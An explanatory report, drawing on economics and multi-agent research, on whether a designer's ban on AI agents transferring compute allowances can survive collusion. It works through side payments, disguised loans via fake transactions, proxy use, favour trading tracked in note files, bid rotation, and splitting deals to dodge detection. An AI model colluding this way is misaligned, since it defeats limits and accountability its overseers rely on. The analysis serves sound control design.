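# Can a ban on transferring resources be enforced among colluding AI agents?

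## What is a non-transferable resource, and why forbid AI agents to trade one?

A non-transferable resource is one that its holder may use but may not give, lend or sell to anyone else. Everyday examples are a driving licence and a concert ticket with the buyer's name on it. The designer of a computer system can restrict AI agents in the same way, by giving each agent its own amount of computing time, credits or access and forbidding it to pass any of that to another agent. The rule is hard to enforce because two agents may both do better by breaking it, and they have several ways to get the effect of a transfer without making one.

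*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. The system plans how to make progress on a task, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. A large language model (LLM) does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents may have the same principal, as when one company uses several agents for purchasing, or different ones, as when two travellers' assistants try to book the same room.

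### What agents hold

An allowance is the amount of a resource that a designer assigns to one agent for its own use. It is usually measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words that language models read and write. Providers also bill by the token. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls tokens a medium of exchange. It reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Tokens differ from currency, however, because nobody can keep one and spend it later. An agent holds a right to have a model process some number of tokens on its account.

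In the experiment in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had an allowance of one graphics processor, 10 hours and 5 million tokens, with an output token counting twice as much as a fresh input token. Each agent could also call only its own model, so one running on Claude Sonnet 5 could not send queries to Claude Opus 5. Other allowances are rates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, it sets these limits for the customer's organisation as a whole. An allowance can also be a form of access, such as permission to use a tool, an account on a code repository or a place in a queue.

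Not every designer gives agents separate allowances. Docker, a company whose software packages and runs other programs, lets users cap a group of agents' total use of dollars, tokens or working time. Docker's *Budget* explains that agents naming the same budget share it, because if each agent had its own copy, a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents. Agents that share a budget don't need transfers. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring work between agents, allows supervised transfers. An agent that hands over a task also hands over part of its budget, and the software subtracts that amount from the agent's own. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount, but the next version fixed this. A ban on transfers is stricter than both arrangements, since each agent has its own allowance and cannot give any of it to another.

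To be effective, the ban needs a binding, meaning a technical or legal device that ties the allowance to its holder, such as an identity check at the point of use. An instruction alone does not do this. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes companies that run several agents on one software-release system or ticket queue and tell each agent which resources are its responsibility, while the platform lets any of them act on everything. When an agent uses up another agent's slot, the log records an ordinary permitted action. Limits on quantity also range from advisory to enforced. The feature in Anthropic's *Task budgets* shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, but the model may exceed it, and the enforced limit is a separate cap on each request's output. Docker's budgets stop a run at the end of the turn in which it crosses the limit. But even a hard stop limits only how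 much an agent uses, so the agent could still use its allowance on another agent's work.

### What a ban can forbid

A designer who bans transfers may want to prevent any of three things. The first is a transfer of the entitlement, in which a unit moves from B's account to A's. The second is a transfer of the benefit, in which B spends its own unit on A's work. The third is compensation of any kind for either one.

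Most rules against transfer cover only the entitlement itself. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), which govern its prepaid and promotional credits, prohibit customers from transferring, selling, giving away or trading them. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) likewise forbid a customer to transfer or sell credits, and add that only the account holder may use them. OpenAI's services agreement also forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software. These rules cover payment only for the credit or the key. A customer who runs a stranger's query on its own account and sends back the answer has transferred neither. Anthropic's requirement that only the account holder use the credits comes closest to covering this case, but it doesn't, because the account holder is the one using them.

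These rules apply to the entitlement itself, as one exception shows. According to OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*, a user can't transfer credits already in their balance but may buy new ones for someone else and send a link to claim them. One person can therefore pay for another's usage. This is reasonable for a company selling credits to people, but a designer who used the same wording to keep agents' shares separate would leave most of the problem unsolved.

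Collusion here means any coordination among some agents, for their own gain, that the rules forbid or the designer did not intend. Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more narrowly, covering only agents of different principals and conduct that the rules prohibit. This report uses the wider definition because agents can often move the benefit of a resource without breaking a written rule, and because agents of one principal can do it too. An agent need not desire or intend the gain, as long as the coordination helps it towards whatever objective its principal set.

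### Reasons for a ban

One reason to forbid trade is fairness among the people the agents serve. Suppose a university gives every student's agent 100 credits a month on a shared computing cluster. If agents can transfer credits, a student with money, or with an unusually persuasive agent, can collect the credits of twenty others. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers giving every user the same initial sum of an agent currency, with which their agents would bid for computing power, datasets and priority slots. This is partly because early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. Since the proposal is itself a market, its case for equal shares is a reason to forbid private deals that undo the equal start, but not all exchange. The paper also acknowledges that users who start with equal sums may still end up with unequal results,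 because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of each unit.

A designer may instead care about how much any one agent can gather, whoever it works for. An operator might give each of a hundred agents one hour of processor time, believing that nobody can train a dangerous model in an hour. An agent that collected all hundred hours might be able to. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general form of this worry, arguing that general capability may first appear in groups of limited agents with complementary skills. A ban on transfers addresses only part of this, since agents can combine their skills by exchanging messages without transferring any of their allowances.

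Limits on individual agents also serve as safety devices. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes ceilings for each session on, among other things, computing cost, irreversible effects and the length of the chain along which agents delegate to one another. The agent cannot renegotiate these ceilings, and they can only shrink as work passes down the chain. Trading would defeat such limits. If each agent may delete ten files, an agent that could borrow the unused quotas of five idle others could delete sixty. Banning transfers is again not enough, because agents can exceed a collective limit without trading, so the fleet also needs a running total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) considers fifty purchasing agents, each with its own cap, that see the same jump in a supplier's price and all decide to buy. Every purchase passes its own check, yet the fleet overdraws its risk limit by a factor of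 2.4 on average, and by a factor of 48 once it has grown to a thousand agents.

Another reason to forbid transfers is accountability. An investigator who finds an action under B's account wants to be able to conclude that B did it. In one test in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the service rejects an agent's credential just as the agent tries to submit code, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. Under the test's judging instructions, using the colleague's credential is a violation because "a credential is an identity, not a key". Reid and colleagues list shared credentials among the reasons an organisation may identify the agent at fault and still be unable to find the principal who should answer for it.

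The last reason for a ban is that if agents' credits trade for dollars, whoever has dollars can buy the agents' priority, and trouble in one economy can spread to the other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a special currency to partly insulate the two economies. They cite the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which they link to automated trading, as a warning. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) work out a scheme of this type in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. When two driverless cars meet at a junction, the one that gives way earns points, called karma, and the one that goes first spends them. Users can get karma only by yielding, so a rich passenger has no advantage over a poor one. Road-access permits that people can trade for money, by contrast, leave the wealthy ahead even though the sellers are compensated.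 The karma scheme must keep karma separate from cash, but it does not need a ban on transfers as such, since karma passes between users all the time. Paying cash for a turn at the junction would break that separation.

### Two agents with ten units each

In the example used from here on, agents A and B each hold 10 units of compute. A has an urgent job, so an extra unit is worth 9 to it. B has little left to do, so it would gain 2 from an extra unit and lose 2 by giving one up. Moving one unit from B to A would therefore make them better off by 7 in total. The ban forbids this transfer, and the official ledger continues to show 10 units for each agent.

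Agents can get round the ban in three ways. A side payment is something of value, such as money, data or work, that agent A gives agent B outside the official system in return for a forbidden transfer or service. In favour trading, B helps A now without payment, expecting help later. In proxy use, B spends its own allowance or access rights on A's work, for example by running A's job on B's own unit. Agents can easily combine these methods, since A can give B a side payment for running the job or owe B a favour for it.

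If B runs the job, the ledger is still correct, but A has had the use of 11 units and B of 9. One of the 20 units has gone to someone other than its intended holder, a leakage of 5 per cent. Both agents have complied with a rule that covers only the entitlement, but they have undermined each of the reasons for having it. The shares are unequal, A has used more compute than its limit allows, and work done for A is recorded under B's name. If A paid in dollars, it has also bought compute with money.

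Few studies test directly whether a ban on transfers survives this sort of pressure. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) and *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents were allowed to transfer resources. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents honoured earlier favours while they bargained over a shared machine, but the experiment was designed to include bargaining. *Permitted but Unauthorized* studies agents that use what they should leave alone, but they take from one another rather than trade. The answer therefore has to rely on economic theory, on what people did with ration coupons, food benefits, named tickets and personal licences, and on experiments with agents whose behaviour is related but not the same.

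## How do side payments defeat a ban on transfers?

In the running example, agent A gains 9 from an extra unit of compute, while agent B loses 2 by giving one up. If A pays B 5 for a unit, A comes out 4 ahead and B 3 ahead, and any other price between 2 and 9 also leaves both better off. Moving all ten of B's units would create a gain of 70 if those values stayed constant, but the gap between them would probably shrink as A finished its most urgent work and B began giving up units it needed. The agents would still have a reason to trade until an extra unit was worth the same to both.

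### How large a penalty would deter the trade

Suppose the designer has a probability p of detecting a ten-unit deal, and on detecting it fines A an amount F_A and B an amount F_B, in the same units as the gains. Suppose also that the agents are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. B will now want a total price of at least 20 + pF_B, to cover both the loss of its units and the expected fine. A will pay at most 90 − pF_A. Some price suits both whenever p(F_A + F_B) is less than 70, so deterrence requires

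p(F_A + F_B) ≥ 70.

The expected joint penalty must be at least as large as the joint gain. With a joint gain of 70 and a 5 per cent chance of detection, the joint fine must be at least 70 / 0.05 = 1,400, which is twenty times the gain.

Whether the deal goes ahead depends only on the sum of the two fines, because the price can adjust to compensate whichever agent is fined more. If the designer fines B 1,000 and A nothing, B's minimum price rises from 20 to 70, which A will still pay. Without a side payment, B would have no reason to take part even with no fine, unless it expected a favour in return.

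The required fine is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the chance of detection. In the last column below, A's job is worth 16 a unit instead of 9.

| Chance of detection | Joint fine needed, one unit (gain of 7) | Ten units (gain of 70) | Ten units, more urgent job (gain of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 5% | 140 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 20% | 35 | 350 | 700 |
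| 50% | 14 | 140 | 280 |

The chance of detection depends partly on how the agents arrange the deal. If each transfer has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, and one detection exposes the whole deal, then moving ten units one at a time carries a risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A joint fine of about 175 is then enough to deter the deal. Agents that know this will move all ten units at once. If large transfers attract more attention than small ones, they will split the deal into small transfers instead.

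A designer may also be unable to impose a fine of 1,400. If the harshest available penalty is to withhold both agents' next ten units, A loses 90 and B loses 20 at the values above, or 110 in total. The agents then still gain from trading, on average, unless the designer detects at least 64 per cent of such deals. Larger penalties would have to fall on the principals or take away many future allowances. The history of ration coupons and food benefits gives some idea of the fines governments impose and the detection rates they achieve.

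### What agents can pay with

The calculation assumes transferable utility, meaning that the parties have some good, usually money, that each values at the same constant rate, so one can hand value to the other without changing the total. They can therefore choose whichever use of their resources creates the largest total and use the payment to divide it. This is why A and B can ignore who officially owns the ten units.

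A single good that the agents can still transfer is enough to defeat the ban. A designer may make compute, storage and queries all non-transferable, but if the agents can send each other dollars, A can buy any of the three from B. If they can't send dollars, A can offer data, finished code or a good review. If B receives only a fraction k of the value that A gives up, the two can still make a deal as long as 9k is greater than 2, so more than three quarters of the value can be lost in the payment. A wasteful payment reduces the gain from the deal, and so the fine that the designer needs. Agents that pursue one shared objective, such as the total profit of the company that runs them both, need no payment.

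Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, study the effect of payments in another setting, where a website pays customers for honest reviews. They also count preferential access to resources, social status and bonus points as payments. In their example, a customer who has hired a plumber earns $1.54 if their review and another customer's are both good, $2.62 if both are bad, and nothing if they differ. If the other customer is honest, honesty earns the most, an expected $1.34 after good service and $1.60 after bad. But if all the customers agree to report bad service whatever happened, each gets $2.62. The website can make such an agreement less attractive by comparing each review with several others and paying most when all but one of them match. But Jurca and Faltings consider resistance impossible when all the customers collude and can pay one another, because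 the group then acts exactly like one person who controls every account. A ban on transfers has the same weakness if it relies on agents having separate interests.

### Bidding rings with and without payments

Economists have studied this difference most closely in auctions. A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete, so that one of them can buy the good cheaply. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, compare a strong ring, whose members can pay one another and keep newcomers out, with a weak ring, whose members cannot pay one another. The strong ring in effect auctions the good again among its members. The weak ring can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid. As *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* explains their result, the weak ring's members all bid the reserve price, the lowest the seller will accept, and the auctioneer's tie-breaking rule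 picks a winner at random.

Suppose two agents bid for an hour on a processor, which is worth 9 to the first and 6 to the second, and the reserve price is 1. If they compete in an ascending auction, the first agent wins at a price of about 6 and gains 3, while the second gains nothing. If they collude and can pay each other, the first agent buys the hour for 1, and they have 8 to share. If they collude but cannot pay each other, both bid 1 and each wins half the time, for an average gain of 4 to the first agent and 2.5 to the second. Both still gain more than by competing, but together they lose 1.5 of the possible 8 because half the time the hour goes to the agent that values it less.

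Identical bids have other drawbacks for a ring. According to *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014), a member can cheat and be sure of winning by bidding slightly above the agreed price, and the authorities can easily spot identical bids. Side payments let the ring use less conspicuous bids. They also give members who drop out a share of the savings, which helps the ring find out which member values the good most, usually through a private "knockout" auction. Rings that meet repeatedly can instead take turns winning, a form of favour trading.

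One ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers ran knockouts like this for 15 to 20 years, mostly for sales at New York auction houses. Asker (2010) analysed records of more than 1,700 of these knockouts in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*. Before a sale, the dealers sent sealed bids to the ring's agent, who worked out the winners and usually bid for the ring at the real auction. For one lot in June 1997, the knockout bids were $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100, and the ring then bought the lot for $6,750. The winner paid $437.50 to the dealer who had bid $8,000 and $187.50 to the one who had bid $7,500. The lowest bidder got nothing because that bid was below the sale price. If the dealers had bid their true valuations in the knockout, competition among them would have pushed the auction price to about $8,000, so the ring saved $1,250 and the winner kept half of that.

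The dealers' knockout bids were probably not their true valuations, because a dealer who lost with a higher bid got a larger side payment. Asker found that this encouraged the dealers to overbid, so the ring sometimes pushed the price above what competition would have produced, though it still benefited overall. The dealers settled their debts every quarter and expelled one early member for failing to pay. There is no record of anyone losing a knockout and then bidding in the real auction. The ring ended when a dealer outside it alerted the antitrust authorities.

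A ban on transfers puts agents roughly in the position of a weak ring, since each receives its share whether or not it has the greatest need. With side payments, they can run a knockout as the stamp dealers did, and software agents could do this in a few messages. A designer who could block every payment would therefore accomplish a lot, at least where agents meet only once.

### Rules that withstand collusion

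A designer might instead look for rules that colluders cannot exploit even if they do pay each other. In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports about their needs or costs into an allocation and official payments. The standard theory assumes that agents choose their reports separately, either because nobody would enforce an agreement between them or because the designer could prevent one at no cost. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) drops this assumption and lets the agents communicate and collude, although each still has information that the others lack. In this approach, an impartial third party proposes a side contract that specifies what the agents report and what they pay each other, and the contract binds everyone who accepts it.

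The assumption that colluders can make enforceable contracts is generous to them, since no court would enforce a contract to break the designer's rules. Che and Kim (2006) accept in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* that some readers may find such powerful collusion unrealistic, but point out that this only strengthens the case for rules that withstand it. Real colluders could get fairly close to an enforceable contract. An intermediary could hold A's payment until B delivers, or the agents could exchange one unit at a time so that neither ever risks much.

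Even with an enforceable contract, colluders can miss worthwhile deals because they don't know each other's needs. Suppose a unit is worth 9 to A, who thinks that giving it up is equally likely to cost B 2 or 6. A can make one offer, which B must accept or refuse. An offer of 6 always succeeds and leaves A with a gain of 3. An offer of 2 gains A 7 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of 3.5. A therefore offers 2, and if B's cost is 6, the deal fails even though it would have created a gain of 3. To avoid such failures, A would have to pay a low-cost B more than its cost, so that B had nothing to gain by pretending that its cost was high. Economists call this extra payment an information rent.

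Che and Kim show how a designer can take advantage of this. In their opening example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job and the buyer pays the higher bid, which averages 2/3 if the suppliers compete. If they collude, the loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1. Che and Kim instead have the buyer pay a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner the amount the winner bid. A supplier with cost θ does best to bid 1/2 + θ/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The lower-cost supplier does the job for 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.3, and the other keeps the remaining 0.067. The suppliers have nothing to gain by colluding, because the buyer pays 2/3 whatever they agree and the job already goes to the one with the lower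 cost.

The general idea is to "sell the firm" to the agents, who pay the designer a fixed amount and keep whatever value is left. This is harder when the designer wants something other than the most efficient outcome, because the colluders would then want to change it. Che and Kim prove that the colluders can't profit from changing it when the agents are risk neutral and their private information is uncorrelated, meaning that knowing one agent's needs doesn't help predict another's. The colluders would have to pay each other the same information rents that the designer would otherwise pay, and they don't have enough left to do so after the fixed payment. If the rules meet an additional condition, the designer can also handle a ring of unknown size, as long as the designer has identified two of its members.

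Correlation between the agents' private information makes the problem harder. It lets the designer check one agent's report against another's, but colluders can coordinate their reports. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, find that the best collusion-proof rules then have to depart from the efficient outcome the designer could reach without collusion. The departure disappears as the correlation becomes almost perfect. Che and Kim attribute the departure to the model having only two agents, and show that with three or more a designer can usually avoid it.

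All this assumes that the agents collude only after they have agreed to take part. If the two suppliers can talk beforehand, they may refuse the job whenever their costs are above 2/3. With costs of 0.8 and 0.9, for instance, both would lose money by accepting. Agents that dislike risk would need extra payment for bearing it, and agents with little cash might be unable to pay an entry fee.

A more basic difficulty is that Che and Kim's guarantee doesn't cover the transfers a ban is meant to prevent. They allow colluders to reallocate goods among themselves, but only in ways that leave the designer's own benefit unchanged. That is reasonable for a buyer who doesn't mind which supplier does the job, but a designer who bans transfers does mind whether A or B uses a unit. Private information may still cause some deals to fail, as in the example of A's low offer, although agents that can show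 each other their task queues would lose little this way.

### Loans through fake transactions

A designer could try to control payments by making agents use an internal currency (scrip) and recording every transaction. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (Friedman, Halpern and Kash, 2006) models a network in which agents do jobs such as sharing files. An agent that wants a job done pays one dollar of scrip to a volunteer, and an agent with no scrip cannot make a request. It makes sense for an agent to volunteer only when its balance is below some threshold, because above that it has enough scrip for the foreseeable future.

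The system has no function for lending, but Friedman and colleagues point out that colluders don't need one. An agent with scrip can request a job, and a partner with none can claim to have done it. The system then moves a dollar to the partner and records an ordinary purchase. This is less reliable if the system picks the volunteer at random, because an outsider may get the job. A designer could also check that the work was done, though Friedman and colleagues leave the problem of agents lying about this to whoever builds a real system. Any service that agents may buy from one another can disguise a loan or a gift.

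*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) presents a model in which pooling scrip in this way often does no harm. An agent with a threshold of k that is equally likely to earn and to spend a dollar can pay for a fraction k/(k + 1) of the requests that someone is willing to fulfil. With a threshold of 4, it can pay for 80 per cent. Two such agents that pool their money behave roughly like one agent, so with a joint threshold of 6, rather than 8, they can pay for 6/7 of these requests, or 86 per cent. They run out less often even though they aim to hold less scrip between them. They also volunteer less often, which leaves more paid work for other agents.

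The effect on outsiders varies with the size of the group. A small group buys nearly all its services from outsiders, who gain because there is less competition for work. As the group grows, its members do more jobs for each other and outsiders lose some business, but they still tend to be better off than if nobody colluded. In a very large group, the members need so little scrip that they compete even less for outside work, and outsiders gain again. Kash and colleagues conclude that collusion in scrip systems "tends to be a net benefit and should be encouraged". In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) suggest that designers could get many of the same benefits by offering official loans, if they can stop borrowers from escaping their debts under new identities. They also note that colluders may find it hard to keep a group together, because what is best for the group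 may not be best for each member.

These results assume that prices are fixed and that the system does not have too much scrip. If agents hold too much on average, they all stop volunteering and the system crashes. Pooling can cause a crash at a lower average holding because members of a pool need less scrip. The model also assumes that agents volunteer only for jobs they can do themselves. If they can pass jobs to their partners, each partner works like an extra identity for the others, so the group wins more of the jobs and outsiders can find it harder to earn scrip. In one calculation by Kash and colleagues, the system without extra identities crashes at an average holding somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5 dollars. If a fifth of the agents create one extra identity each, it has already crashed at 9.5 dollars.

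Passing on a file is awkward, but Kash and colleagues consider it fairly easy for an agent to pass a computation to a partner and return the answer. Many AI agents' allowances are for computation. The benefit to outsiders also depends on whether they can earn scrip by working. Under a ban on transfers, the designer assigns each agent a fixed allowance that it cannot increase by working, so a third agent gains nothing when A and B pool theirs.

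## Can agents trade favours when nothing can be paid?

Suppose the designer blocks every payment between A and B, including payments in data or good reviews. B may still run A's job on its own compute today because it expects A to do the same for it next week. No court or intermediary has to enforce this arrangement. Each agent keeps to it as long as breaking it would leave the agent worse off.

### When a favour is worth doing

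Suppose two agents each have a probability p, in each period, of needing a favour that the other can do. The agent that receives the favour gains b, and the agent that does it loses c. A benefit one period ahead counts for only a fraction d of the same benefit now, either because the principal prefers early results or the agent may have stopped running by then. If either agent refuses a request, they never help each other again.

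When A asks for help, B can save c by refusing, but it then gives up the rest of the relationship. In each later period B would have received favours worth pb on average and done favours costing pc. The weights on those periods, d + d² + d³ and so on, add up to d/(1 − d). Helping therefore pays if

c ≤ d/(1 − d) × p(b − c).

With b = 10, c = 4 and p = 0.1, the relationship is worth 0.6 a period to each agent, and d must be at least 4/4.6, or about 0.87. At that value, all future periods together count as much as 6.7 undiscounted periods, in which B expects to need help 0.67 times. B will do a favour now even if it expects less than one in return, because an agent gains much more from receiving a favour than it loses by doing one. The gap is wider in the running example, where b = 9 and c = 2, so d need only be 0.74.

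Meeting the condition makes favour trading possible but doesn't guarantee it. An agent that expects no help in return has no reason to give any, so two agents that start by refusing each other may keep refusing.

### Changing partners

A designer can try to separate the agents before one can return the other's favour. If a pair stays together from one period to the next with probability q, and never meets again once separated, then dq replaces d in the condition. At d = 0.99, the arrangement in the example fails if q is below about 0.88, which is equivalent to pairs staying together for less than about eight periods on average.

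| Chance of needing a favour in a period (p) | Lowest d at which helping pays | Lowest q at which it pays, if d = 0.99 | Average life of a pair at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.985 | 0.995 | 207 periods |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 17 periods |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 8 periods |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 3 periods |

Separating agents disrupts their work more when they need each other more often. Researchers have begun to test partner replacement on AI agents.

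The calculation assumes that former partners never meet again, which is unrealistic in a small fleet. If the designer shuffles 14 agents into new pairs every period, any two of them meet about once every 13 periods. With d = 0.99, that is often enough for an agent that remembers each partner separately to keep helping, but with 16 agents, pairs meet too rarely for this.

Even in a large fleet, other agents may punish a refusal on the victim's behalf. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only its own experience. Every agent helps until a partner refuses, then refuses everyone, so refusals spread through the group and eventually reach the agent that started them. If 1,000 agents pair off at random each period and every pair has something to exchange, refusals would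 reach more than half of them in about ten periods. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) found that this can work without agents being excessively patient, and can survive a small rate of error.

Contagion is much less robust to agents that always refuse. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, explains that even a small fixed share of them makes cooperation collapse in a large enough anonymous group. The agents never know exactly how many of them always refuse, so one more makes almost no difference to how the others behave. An ordinary agent can therefore refuse every time too and lose almost nothing. In a fleet of AI agents, the ones that always refuse would be those that obey the ban. A designer who could make even a few per cent of a large fleet obey it reliably might stop this form of favour trading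 among the rest.

Agents can get around this problem if they can recognise one another and exchange information. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip about everyone else's standing before they decide whether to help. A shared record also works. In one version, an agent keeps a good record as long as it helps partners with good records and refuses partners with bad ones. Any other behaviour gives it a bad record permanently. The record has to cover both agents in each meeting, because if it lists only an agent's own refusals, nobody can tell whether the agent was cheating or punishing a cheat.

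With a reliable record of this kind, an agent that refuses one partner loses the help of all future partners. The probability q then drops out of the condition, and the threshold for d returns to 0.87 however often the designer changes the pairs. Errors in the record weaken this threat. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that community enforcement suits low-stakes relationships best. In laboratory games with people, Camera and Casari observed cooperation even among anonymous strangers, and some forms of monitoring and punishment increased it significantly.

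### Counting favours when needs are private

So far, we have assumed that A can tell when B could help but refuses. In practice, B can say that it needs all ten of its units, and A may have no way to check. If A punished every failure to help, it would end the relationship the first time B really did need them all. The agents do better to keep count of favours and reward help when it comes.

Möbius analysed a running count of favours in 2001, and *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) studies a simple version. Two agents start with an equal number of imaginary chips. Whoever does a favour gains a chip from the other, and an agent with no chips gets no help until it has done a favour. The agents transfer nothing, because both can work out the balance from what they have seen. If there are M chips in all, each possible division of them is equally likely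 in the long run. Each agent is therefore out of chips 1/(M + 1) of the time, and the pair carries out M/(M + 1) of the favours worth doing.

More chips allow more favours, but an agent that already holds several gains less from each extra chip, because it will have to wait longer to use it. Eventually the next chip is worth less than c, and the agent starts pretending that it has nothing to spare. How much either agent can owe therefore depends on how patient they are. With b = 10, c = 4 and a 10 per cent chance in each period that each agent can help the other, the limits are as follows.

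| Value of d | Most chips the pair can sustain | Share of worthwhile favours done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.999 | 15 | 94% |

With a single chip, the agents take turns. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) shows that this requires the same patience as when needs are visible, a d of about 0.87 in the example. At that d, the pair loses half of its possible gain because needs are private, but it can still trade.

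They also find a better arrangement in which debts shrink. If a period passes without a favour, the agent that is owed one loses part of its claim. This gives it a reason to keep doing small favours, which keep its claim at full size. In the example with d = 0.95, this raises the share of the possible gain only from 50 to 52 per cent. Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, allow more flexible counting and find considerably higher gains than from exchanging chips one for one. In their best arrangements, an agent earns less credit for a favour if the other already owes it a lot, and debts again shrink in periods without favours.

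A pair could instead stop trading favours for a while after any period without one, regardless of who was at fault. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell show that this can do better than counting if such periods are rare. In the example, neither agent can help in eight periods out of ten, so even a pair that always helped when it could would spend most of its time in these suspensions.

Simple counting also has limits, even when agents are patient. Olszewski and Safronov prove that it comes close to the best possible outcome for two patient agents in symmetric positions when each agent's need is either high or low. It may fall short when there are more than two levels of need. With more than two agents, several may have contributed to one favour or benefited from it, so they must decide who owes whom. These problems make it harder for agents to get the full gain from trading favours, but they offer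 little reassurance to a designer who wants no leakage at all.

### Taking turns at auctions

An auction gives colluding bidders an easy favour to trade, since one can help another just by not competing. In the earlier auction of processor hours, with its reserve price of 1, suppose that two agents meet repeatedly and that each hour is worth either 9 or 6 to each of them, with equal and independent chances. If they compete, their combined gain averages 1.5 an hour. If they take turns winning at the reserve price, it averages 6.5. If they could always give the hour to the agent that values it more, it would average 7.25, the most they could achieve. Taking turns gives the same average gain as submitting identical bids at the reserve price and letting a random tie-break decide, and it looks less suspicious.

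To get closer to 7.25, an agent with little need must give up its turn when the other has an urgent job. *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Aoyagi, 1998) studies bidders who talk before each auction and base future turns on what they said. A bidder that reports a high need and wins is in a worse position in later auctions, so it has less reason to exaggerate. Aoyagi shows that when bidders' valuations are private and independent, such a scheme gives them strictly more than any scheme based only on their current reports. Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz note in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* that for patient bidders who communicate, promises of future gains are almost as good as payments.

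A ban on communication would reduce the gain from collusion but not eliminate it. Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions*, constructs a scheme in which two bidders, without messages or payments, do better than they would by simply taking turns. Hiding bidders' identities may reduce the gain further. According to *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, bidders who see only who won, and have not agreed on a strategy in advance, cannot collude if they never treat one named bidder differently from another. But once a win distinguishes a bidder from the others, sufficiently patient bidders can recover approximately the full collusive gain. Language models have also taken turns winning in experimental auctions.

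### Why banning a token doesn't ban the ledger

Chips, turns and good records can each serve some of the purposes of money. *Money is Memory* (Kocherlakota, 1996) formally compares money with memory in economies where nobody can commit to a future action. It defines money as an object in fixed supply that nobody consumes or uses in production, and memory as an agent's knowledge of the full history of everyone with whom it has had direct or indirect contact. The main result is that people can achieve any allocation with memory that they can achieve with money, though the reverse is not always true.

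A balance of money summarises what its holder has done for others and received from them, so agents that know the history can calculate the balance each of them would have had. If the designer of a scrip system like that of Friedman and colleagues abolished the scrip, the agents could use the log of past jobs to work out who would have run out, and refuse to work for those agents. Agents can therefore make the same trades under a ban on tokens, provided they have a good enough record and are patient enough to act on it.

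Agents may not need full histories to trade favours. *Money versus memory* finds that they can reach the best outcome even if each agent's record covers only its very recent past, but money may still help if the record leaves out trading opportunities. For example, a log may show that B did no favours last week without showing whether B had any units to spare. The same private information limits the use of chips, and it gives a ban on tokens some value.

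Agents that can read the logs of who ran which job can use them to keep track of favours. The designer can avoid this by letting only investigators read the logs, though each agent would still remember its own dealings and could tell others about them.

### Which features of AI agents matter

Memory matters most, because none of these arrangements can start without it. An agent that begins each session with no record of earlier ones can't repay a favour or punish a refusal. But many agents can keep notes in files, and a few lines would be enough to record a balance of chips.

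A short life lowers d. Even if the principal doesn't care when results arrive, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of shutting down after each period has a d of only 0.95. In the example, a chance above 13 per cent makes helping unprofitable. A fixed shutdown date known to both agents is more damaging. Neither has any reason to help in the last period, so neither has anything to lose by refusing in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This reasoning fails if a successor takes over the agent's notes and the others hold it responsible for the favours its predecessor owed. The relationship can then outlast the agents in it, and d and q depend on how long the principal keeps the work going.

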